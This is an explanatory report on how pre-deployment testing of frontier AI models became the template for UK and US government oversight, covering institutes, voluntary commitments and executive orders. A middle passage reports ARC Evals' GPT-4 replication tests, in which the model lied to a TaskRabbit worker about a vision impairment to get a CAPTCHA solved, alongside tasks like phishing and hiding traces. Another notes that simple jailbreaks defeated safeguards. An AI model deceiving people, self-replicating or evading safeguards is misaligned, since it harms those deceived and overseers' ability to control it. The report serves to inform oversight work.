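# Pre-deployment model testing as the default template for government AI oversight

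## What is testing a model before release, and what else can a government do?

Pre-deployment testing means examining an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its public release. Testers try to find out what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards against harmful use withstand attack. AI companies and a few nonprofit organisations did this first. Governments began in 2023, when Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States followed with the US AI Safety Institute, a body in the Commerce Department that was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

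Both bodies focus on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. When they began, neither had the legal power to make a company hand over a model or to forbid its release.

### Models and integrations

A model is the trained program, as distinct from the product that uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 and ChatGPT to illustrate the difference. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and other software.

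An integration is a model placed in a particular product or organisation, together with its tools, data, users and human checks. Suppose a hospital connects a model to its patient records and has nurses approve its drafts, while a bank connects the same model to its complaints line without human approval. These two integrations can fail in quite different ways. A tester who has only the model cannot examine the hospital's records, its nurses or the bank's customers.

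Starting with the model still makes sense because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to every product that relies on it. A tester who finds the fault before release finds it for all of those products. Bengio and colleagues add that such wide use also makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult, because developers and regulators struggle to track everything a model supports.

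### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government paper that set out UK AISI's job, describes plans to evaluate abilities, tendencies and safeguards, each of which requires rather different work.

To evaluate ability, testers probe the limits of what a model can do, such as whether it can exploit a software flaw or correct a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous pathogen. This takes elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time to draw out a model's full ability. If testers do this poorly, a model may fail a task it is able to do.

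Testers evaluate behaviour by watching what the model does when it has several options, for example whether it deceives its supervisors or works around their attempts to intervene. They evaluate safeguards by attacking the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account checks. Deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail is usually called red-teaming.

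The difference affects what testers need from a company. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for both the planned release and a "helpful only" version without harmlessness training. It also asks for a way to switch safeguards on and off. If testers have only the release version, its refusals can keep them from measuring what the model is able to do.

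A good result on one kind of test also cannot make up for a missing result on another. Strong filters may be enough protection while a company runs a model on its own computers. They protect much less if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone who downloads the weights can work on removing the protections, and the company cannot take the weights back. The safety of such a release therefore has to be judged mostly by tests of what the model is able to do.

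### The life of a model

Developers first train a model on enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months. They then refine it, typically alternating between refinement and tests until the model meets their specification. After that, employees begin to use it, sometimes well before anyone outside the company hears of it. Leading companies have in-house systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public, according to Bengio and colleagues, and outsiders know little about how the companies use them.

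Next, the company often releases the model to chosen customers or partners before releasing it to the public, either through its own service or by publishing the weights. The developer builds its own product around the model before the public launch, and the hospital and the bank integrate the model into their systems afterward. The company continues to update the model for as long as it stays in service. It may retrain the model, connect it to web search or let it take in longer documents, and any of these changes can make an earlier test out of date.

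Testing could happen at any point along this line. Just before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a set of possible practices for AI companies. The document recommends evaluating a model's predecessors before training starts, the model itself at set points during training, the finished model before release, and the released model at regular intervals. It also advises companies to deploy in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones.

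UK AISI tests models both before and after release. Its staff have named events that would justify retesting a model, such as a major update, a new tool, or an outsider's discovery of a way to get more capability out of it. But these agencies are best known for testing models in the short period between the end of training and the public launch. The usual label, "pre-deployment testing", is slightly misleading because the developer's own staff may already be using the model every day.

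### Four other approaches

Under licensing, an activity or product is forbidden until a public authority permits it. The authority examines the developer's evidence, and often the developer too, before sale or even before training. It can refuse permission, attach conditions or revoke the licence.

Post-market surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of evidence about a product once it is in use. The maker usually gathers complaints, usage records and repeat tests, and a regulator reviews them. Depending on the law, the regulator may be able to order a warning, a change or a withdrawal.

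An incident regime sets out which failures companies must report, to whom and how fast, and who investigates them. Investigators look at one event or near-miss after it happens, and they may have the power to compel evidence even where another body holds the power to punish or to order changes.

Deployment-context review assesses one integration of a model in the setting where people will use it, including its effects on people who never chose to use it. The deploying organisation or its sector's regulator does the review before the integration goes live and after major changes. A regulator with the right powers can stop that use while leaving the model on sale everywhere else.

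Pieces of all this already exist. In its 2023 menu, the UK government suggested that companies report incidents and near-misses to the authorities, and that organisations deploying a model evaluate it for their own context. Those were only suggestions, but Bengio and colleagues describe laws that go further. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act covers serious-incident reporting. The Act also requires assessments of how some high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, which comes close to deployment-context review. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for companies' safety frameworks and for incident reporting.

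The categories overlap. A surveillance programme may rerun old tests, and a licensing authority would almost certainly want test results before it issued a licence. Testing is a way of finding something out, while licensing is a rule about who may sell, so it makes little sense to ask which is better.

### Testing that informs and testing that decides

Much of the dispute over testing comes from confusing two arrangements, which could use identical tests. In the first, officials test a model and report their findings to the company, and perhaps to ministers or the public, but the company decides what to do next. In the second, the company is not allowed to sell the model until it passes.

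Britain explicitly chose the first arrangement. The UK government wrote in 2023 that UK AISI was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions, and would not aim to designate any system as safe. The institute later added a scientific reason to this legal one, as its staff thought the science was "too nascent" for tests to work as certification.

Washington took the same position on paper. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, so testing would come before even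 a limited release. Under another clause, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also interprets the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. Practice may not have matched the text, since Washington also began to restrict releases in 2026.

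Car safety follows a third pattern, which the Associated Press compared with AI testing in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Federal researchers crash cars into walls with dummies inside, publish the data and use it to set national standards that bind every manufacturer. The voluntary AI tests do not lead to comparable binding standards.

A test that decides whether a model can be released requires more than a test that only informs. Someone has to set a pass mark. Officials must be able to demand the model, which they currently request, and they need statutory power, meaning authority given by legislation, to stop its sale. One intermediate option is a law that requires every developer to submit its models but leaves the release decision to the company.

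Information can still be useful without the power to act on it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. However, several of these companies had already published frameworks promising extra protection in such a case, so this is poor evidence of how a company that had made no such promise would act.

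### When testing would count as the default

This report examines the claim that testing before release has become the default template for government oversight of advanced AI, the tool British and American officials turn to first. That wording is loose enough to be hard to refute, but the claim can be checked if it means that new AI agencies spend most of their effort on testing, that officials build their other tools around test results, and that new proposals start from testing.

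Most official descriptions suggest that testing is the main activity of these institutes, though money and staff time would be the best evidence of effort. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* introduced the institute in November 2023 as "tasked with testing the safety of emerging types of AI". Evaluation was listed first among its initial functions, ahead of research and information exchange, and testing before and after deployment is again the first activity listed in the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The international network of such institutes put evaluation in its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

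Accounts showing that most of the money went to other work would seriously weaken the claim. One hint of this is that the AI Security Institute now describes its mission on the government's website as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and mentions research and mitigations but not model testing. The American institute's work has become harder to judge. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to a report carried by ABC News.

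Whether the other tools also depend on testing can be judged by what triggers them. The UK government suggested in 2023 that companies set risk thresholds in advance, based partly on evaluations, and that a model reaching a threshold should lead to stronger safeguards, a notice to the authorities or a pause. Such a scheme depends heavily on testing. An incident regime triggered by harm to a person, regardless of the model's earlier test results, would be evidence against testing as the default template. The European and Californian reporting rules look like examples, although they were made by legislatures rather than the new testing agencies.

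British officials never presented testing as sufficient. Evaluation and red-teaming were one of nine processes in their 2023 menu, which they said was in no order of importance, and the UK government wrote in UK AISI's founding paper that evaluations alone could not ensure safe development. This suggests that officials did not plan to rely on testing alone, but it does not show where their effort went afterwards.

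One new bill that began from licensing or incident reporting would be weak evidence against the claim that testing is the default, since a default allows exceptions, but a run of such bills would seriously undermine it. Executive Order 14409 is a mixed case. Its section on frontier models starts from a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, but the longer section before it deals with defending government networks and with a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it to the public.

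## How did testing move from AI companies into the British government?

Companies and nonprofits tested models before the British government took up the practice. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what the company counted as six months of safety work.

### OpenAI's outside testers

More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI examine GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's account of the model's risks and safeguards. Their fields included law, education, fairness, chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. They attacked some versions that had few safeguards and others with safeguards that OpenAI was still developing. The company used the findings to build automatic tests and to train the model to refuse more requests, and it repeated the process as it added protections.

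Testers studying weapons risks put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours with no loss of accuracy, but they could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. Security specialists found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks to exploit them. Another tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule search and a tool for checking chemical catalogues, and used them together to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI noted that someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for dangerous compounds.

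OpenAI wrote that the way it picked these people probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The British government later recruited from much the same communities.

OpenAI, not the testers, decided on GPT-4's release. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names the testers and notes that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's deployment plans. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI developers, and they predicted that a further six-month delay would reduce the pressure to race. The company weighed this advice and described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from real use.

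### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

One group of testers, ARC Evals, examined whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which meant earning money, setting up copies of itself and making itself harder to shut down. The test scenario assumed that someone ran the model on a rented cloud computer and gave it a little money and an account for querying a language model. ARC Evals, now called METR, was then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit co-founded by Paul Christiano, who had earlier run a safety team at OpenAI.

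ARC Evals connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. The testers then had the model attempt some of the smaller tasks that replication might involve: phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

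In the TaskRabbit test, GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

This was only one step of many, and ARC Evals found GPT-4 ineffective at the task as a whole. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own, but the tests were incomplete. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model, or give it extra training, for the task. It also did not have the version that OpenAI eventually released, which could handle longer text and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version, with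 fine-tuning by ARC, but it released GPT-4 before anyone had done those tests.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) described the method more fully in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents (programs in which a model acts through software tools) from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest ones. ARC Evals called the work a pilot study of the kind of evaluation that safe development would need.

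METR wrote on an earlier version of its website that the decision to release an AI that might cause a global catastrophe "can't lie only with the company that creates it". But OpenAI alone decided whether to release GPT-4. ARC Evals could test the model because OpenAI had granted it access, and it had no means of delaying the launch.

### A proposal for companies and governments

Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed this practice as public policy. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities and nonprofits, and included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The paper records that ARC Evals had run its replication test on Claude, as well as GPT-4, before wider release.

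Shevlane and colleagues point out that developers cannot foresee everything a large model will learn to do. Some of these abilities may be dangerous, and a model that has them could do serious damage even through a product that looks harmless. Rules that consider only how people use a product could therefore miss the danger. Someone has to examine the model itself to find out whether it can cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to.

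"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defined extreme harm as, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of political order. It listed nine types of dangerous ability, including cyberattack, deception, help with weapons and the self-replication that ARC Evals had tested for. Its rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued the wrong goals.

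The paper excludes harms that depend heavily on the wider economy and society, because testing a model reveals less about them. It also excludes harms from models that do important jobs badly, on the view that existing tests of accuracy would address those better. These limits are reasonable for a paper about extreme risks, but they would be serious gaps in a government's whole approach to AI.

The proposal also went well beyond voluntary testing. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to monitor models after release and have systems for reporting incidents. They suggested that policymakers make outside audits compulsory and write the evaluations into regulation, making clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed. They wrote that evaluation was necessary but "not sufficient". Britain adopted much of the testing programme without the compulsory parts.

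Four of the paper's 21 authors later joined the British effort, advised it, or were seconded to it. That is good evidence of a connection but does not prove that the paper caused the policy. The GPT-4 tests came before the paper, and ministers were already spending money on advanced AI.

### One researcher and £100 million

On 24 April 2023 British ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes a plan to invest in infrastructure for such models and in procurement for public services, so that Britain would have its own "sovereign" capabilities. Officials expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The announcement emphasised safety and reliability, largely as a way to build trust and encourage adoption,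 but it included no plan to test companies' models before release.

Seven weeks later, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, now described the same £100 million as funding for AI safety. He said that the technology's pioneers were warning of extreme risks. He also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, partly to help build better evaluations. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that nobody yet knew what type of data the companies would share.

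Ministers chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, to run the taskforce. When he arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field. With a summit due in November, the department could hardly have developed a testing programme without outside help.

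On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the minister Viscount Camrose told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. He still expected it to pursue its older aims of strengthening British AI and delivering uses for it in the public sector.

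The same day, in its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) made what became the standard argument for government testing. It said that technical evaluations were critical and that a neutral third party had to develop them, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". This is a good reason not to leave the tests to the companies, but not a reason to choose tests over, say, a licensing system or a duty to report accidents. The taskforce went straight from arguing for a neutral tester to working to become one.

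### What the taskforce carried over

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June to 50 in early September. By 30 October it had reached 150, according to the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The increase showed that the department was gaining expertise it had badly lacked. Counting experience this way also gave him a reason to hire from AI companies and the safety groups around them, where much of that experience was.

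The early recruits included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join was the hardest part of the job, because the government could not match what companies paid. By the end of October he had also signed up 11 outside organisations. Several of these people and groups had already worked on testing for AI companies or had helped write the May proposal.

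| Person or organisation | Earlier work | Role in the British effort |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Tested GPT-4 and Claude before release | Partner from September 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Ran a safety team at OpenAI, co-founded the Alignment Research Center, co-wrote the May 2023 paper | Member of the advisory board |
| Jade Leung | Worked on AI governance at OpenAI, co-wrote the May 2023 paper | Joined in October 2023, later chief technology officer |
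| Divya Siddarth | Co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, co-wrote the May 2023 paper | Secondment to develop social evaluations |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Led the safety evaluation of Codex at OpenAI | Led cybersecurity work for the partner firm Trail of Bits |
| Dan Hendrycks | Outside tester of GPT-4 | Led work by the partner Center for AI Safety |
| Geoffrey Irving | Led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Research director from February 2024 |

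Testing methods moved into the government along with people. The taskforce arranged for ARC Evals, which already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, to help it assess risks "just beyond the frontier". Officials later put autonomous replication and the ability to deceive human operators on UK AISI's own list of evaluations. Both had also been on Shevlane and colleagues' list.

The staff's industry backgrounds do not show that they lacked independence, since few people without such a background knew how to do the work. The taskforce applied its department's normal conflict-of-interest rules. A list of former employers is not enough to determine whether the transfer amounted to cognitive capture, in which a regulator adopts an industry's way of seeing a problem.

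The government also added national security expertise. Three of the first seven advisers were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor, sat on the board to speak for the use of AI in medicine. Private testers could not easily supply the secret knowledge needed to judge some weapons risks, which became one of the main official reasons for keeping a testing team inside the government.

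### From taskforce to institute

On 2 November 2023 the taskforce became UK AISI. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave the government's reasons in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee. She wrote that companies' own safety research had no common standard and that only governments could run evaluations that involved national security. She also argued that ministers could not regulate AI well until they understood it better.

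The change divided the original taskforce's work. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the new institute kept the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept responsibility for finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. The department's two tasks had been the main purposes of the £100 million in April. Little more than six months later, testing had a permanent institution and a promise of annual funding until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need for it.

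The UK government gave a further reason in the founding paper. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. An institute with its own access to the systems could check the results, but that access still depended on the companies. At the end of October, more than four months after Sunak's speech, Hogarth's team wrote that it had been working with the companies to secure access.

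### What companies and governments agreed at Bletchley

The Bletchley summit gave the arrangement international backing. On its second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the broader Bletchley Declaration on AI risks but did not take part in this meeting.

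The agreement on testing was a chair's statement, the host's summary of what the participants had accepted. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants acknowledged that the risks of new models needed rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Companies would remain responsible for devising their own safety tests. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also evaluated frontier models developed in their countries. They planned to build up public testing teams and to share results when it was safe.

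The statement does not require companies to hand over a model, set a minimum period for testing or specify any consequence if the results are bad. Such terms suited an institute without legal powers, but officials sometimes described them as firmer than they were. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". The statement is vaguer, with the participants highlighting "the mutual benefit" of working together on outside evaluations before deployment.

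The UK government presented the agreement as a move away from companies being solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. This fairly described who would gather the evidence, but the companies still decided whether to release their models.

### The first government tests

Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, that by February 2024 UK AISI already had 23 technical researchers and more than 20 partner organisations, and had started testing models before release. In May, the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) gave the number of researchers as more than 30 and confirmed that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment. Hogarth wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies but did not name the model.

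UK AISI's first published results came from a different exercise, which it ran in April 2024 on models that were already public. Its staff tested the models' cyber abilities, chemical and biological knowledge, and ability to act autonomously, and also attacked their safeguards. They found that the models could supply some knowledge that could be used for harm but struggled in other areas. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals, defeated the safeguards.

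Within a year of Hogarth's arrival, the government could test a model before its release, as ARC Evals had done with GPT-4. But the public initially learned less about what the government's test found. OpenAI had published a short account of ARC Evals' tasks and findings when it released GPT-4. In its May 2024 progress report, UK AISI gave no findings from its pre-deployment test and did not say whether the company had changed anything.

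### The proposals that received less effort

The founding paper had set out a broader programme. Its possible steps for UK AISI included supporting a process for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities of AI systems already in use, and collecting and sharing data on how people use AI. Officials pointed to parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. They said only that the institute "could" take these steps, and made no firm promise that it would.

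Hogarth did not mention a public reporting channel in his February or May 2024 progress reports. In February he said the institute would study which tasks people use AI for at home and at work, but he announced no system in either report for collecting such usage data from companies.

Tests of societal impact received much more attention. The founding paper made them one of four areas for early evaluation, covering psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination and effects on democracy. The taskforce had already arranged secondments from the Collective Intelligence Project to develop social evaluations. In October 2023 it recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a machine learning ethics team at Twitter, and it prepared a demonstration of societal harms for Bletchley.

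By February Chowdhury had stepped back, partly to focus on other projects. The institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead the work on societal impacts. That programme was clearly active, but the first published results, in May, did not include it.

One likely reason for the difference is that the taskforce could hire people who already knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the promise Sunak announced covered access to models, not usage records or users' complaints. UK AISI's leaders understood the limits of this work. In the May report, Hogarth wrote that many risks would come from deploying a model in a given context, and he announced a programme to make society more resilient to them.

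### A new name in 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

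People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told the newspaper he was "deeply concerned". Hogarth said the focus had been on security from the start.

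Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 documents. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for early evaluation. Markson quotes a government statement from the same week that promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The claim fits the institute's first published results much better, which were mostly about security and included nothing on bias. The 2025 announcement brought the official remit closer to UK AISI's most visible work, although the remit included fraud and child sexual abuse, which had not been on Shevlane and colleagues' list of extreme risks.

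## How did the United States come to adopt the same approach?

In the United States, as in Britain, the companies made promises before the government had anyone to test their models. In July 2023, a month after Sunak announced early access for Britain, seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy organisation EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

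### The companies' promises of July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments, and testing comes first. The companies agreed to red-team new models for every major public release, using their own staff and outside experts. They would pay particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical equipment, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The tests of GPT-4 had already covered much of this, including ARC Evals' work on self-replication.

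The testing commitment applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It did not cover weaker new models or risky new uses of existing ones.

The other commitments included protecting unreleased weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who found faults, labelling AI-generated images and sound, and publishing reports on each major new model. None of the eight assigned testing to a government agency. Claims Journal (2023) pointed out that the commitments called for some outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

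Biden's officials presented the commitments as temporary. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered much the same issues. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, left open whether they would help or block regulation. Three years later, the Congressional Research Service still listed mandatory pre-release testing among the proposals before Congress.

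### What Executive Order 14110 required

On 30 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, Biden made part of this compulsory. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the commerce secretary to demand reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful "dual-use" models, meaning ones that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

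Each company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

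Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

The reporting section gave officials a right to information about companies' tests, but not to run tests themselves. It did not require companies to hand over a model or wait for approval before releasing it. Before NIST's guidance, a company that had done no red-teaming on the listed subjects had no results to report.

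Testing was only one part of a broad order that also covered workers' rights, discrimination, privacy and consumer protection. The order asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the training and release of models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Testing by agreement outlasted most of the order, which would have been hard to predict in late 2023.

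### Why the institute went to a standards body

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, where she also welcomed Britain's new institute and promised a formal partnership with it (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) later wrote that the Biden administration had set up American testing to mirror the British and European bodies. The firm credited those bodies with "direct oversight and review" of frontier models, which overstates UK AISI's power.

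The new institute became part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards and does not regulate. The Department of Commerce (2023) said it chose NIST for its long history of developing standards. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a law that took effect in January 2021 already required NIST to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Biden had also just asked NIST, in his order, for guidance on red-teaming. Without a new AI law, the administration could give NIST more of this work much more easily than it could create a regulator.

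In April 2023, the AI company Anthropic called for $15 million for NIST's work on AI measurement and standards and described the idea as "shovel-ready", according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, gave another reason for staying out of regulation. She said in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, that frontier models were so new and changed so quickly that the institute had to be "nimble". She also thought that industry had "a real incentive to get this right". Her first point is a fair argument for an advisory body, but it explains little about this one, because an institute inside NIST had no regulatory powers to give up.

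The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported in November 2023 that Congress had provided no money for the new institute and that NIST had only about 20 employees working on emerging technologies and responsible AI. Britain's taskforce, by contrast, had its funding before ministers settled on testing.

The first American plans also put more weight on standards than the British ones did. The Department of Commerce said the institute would help develop standards for testing and provide places where researchers could evaluate risks. In a speech published by NIST (2023), the agency's director, Laurie Locascio, said the approach combined "ambitious voluntary measures" with standards and the ability to evaluate models. By May 2024, the institute planned to test advanced models itself, according to the ARC Advisory Group, a technology research firm.

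### Access to models in 2024

At first the American institute relied partly on British results. UK AISI tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the Americans, as Anthropic wrote in a passage quoted in the online post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

The institute announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the agreements set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

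These agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The Congressional Research Service identified two further gaps: the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies.

The first joint British and American test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published a report on 19 November, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They ran separate tests in parallel, which may be why MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks.

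The institutes next tested OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released the model on 5 December, and the institutes published their report on 18 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that specialists from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped the American testers with cyber and biological questions. In both cases the company learned the results before launch, but the public did not see them until two to four weeks after it.

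Between the announcement of the agreements and the first joint report, Biden made this work a more formal part of national security policy. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October, made the institute the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". Other agencies were to develop classified tests, with the National Security Agency covering cyberattacks and the Energy Department covering nuclear risks.

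Under the memorandum, if an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations for reducing the risk. Even then, the memorandum gave the institute no power to delay the release.

### What survived the change of government

Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order. Before he took office, industry groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others asked Congress to protect the institute by funding it and making it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*.

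Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its requirement that companies report their training plans, security measures and red-team results. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, criticised the order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

The institute survived. The Department of Commerce had announced it as its own body to support the work the order assigned to the department, though news reports often say the order created it. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary and did not depend on the reporting requirement.

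In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of his statement. His instructions, as the House Science Committee summarised them, were still close to those in Biden's memorandum.

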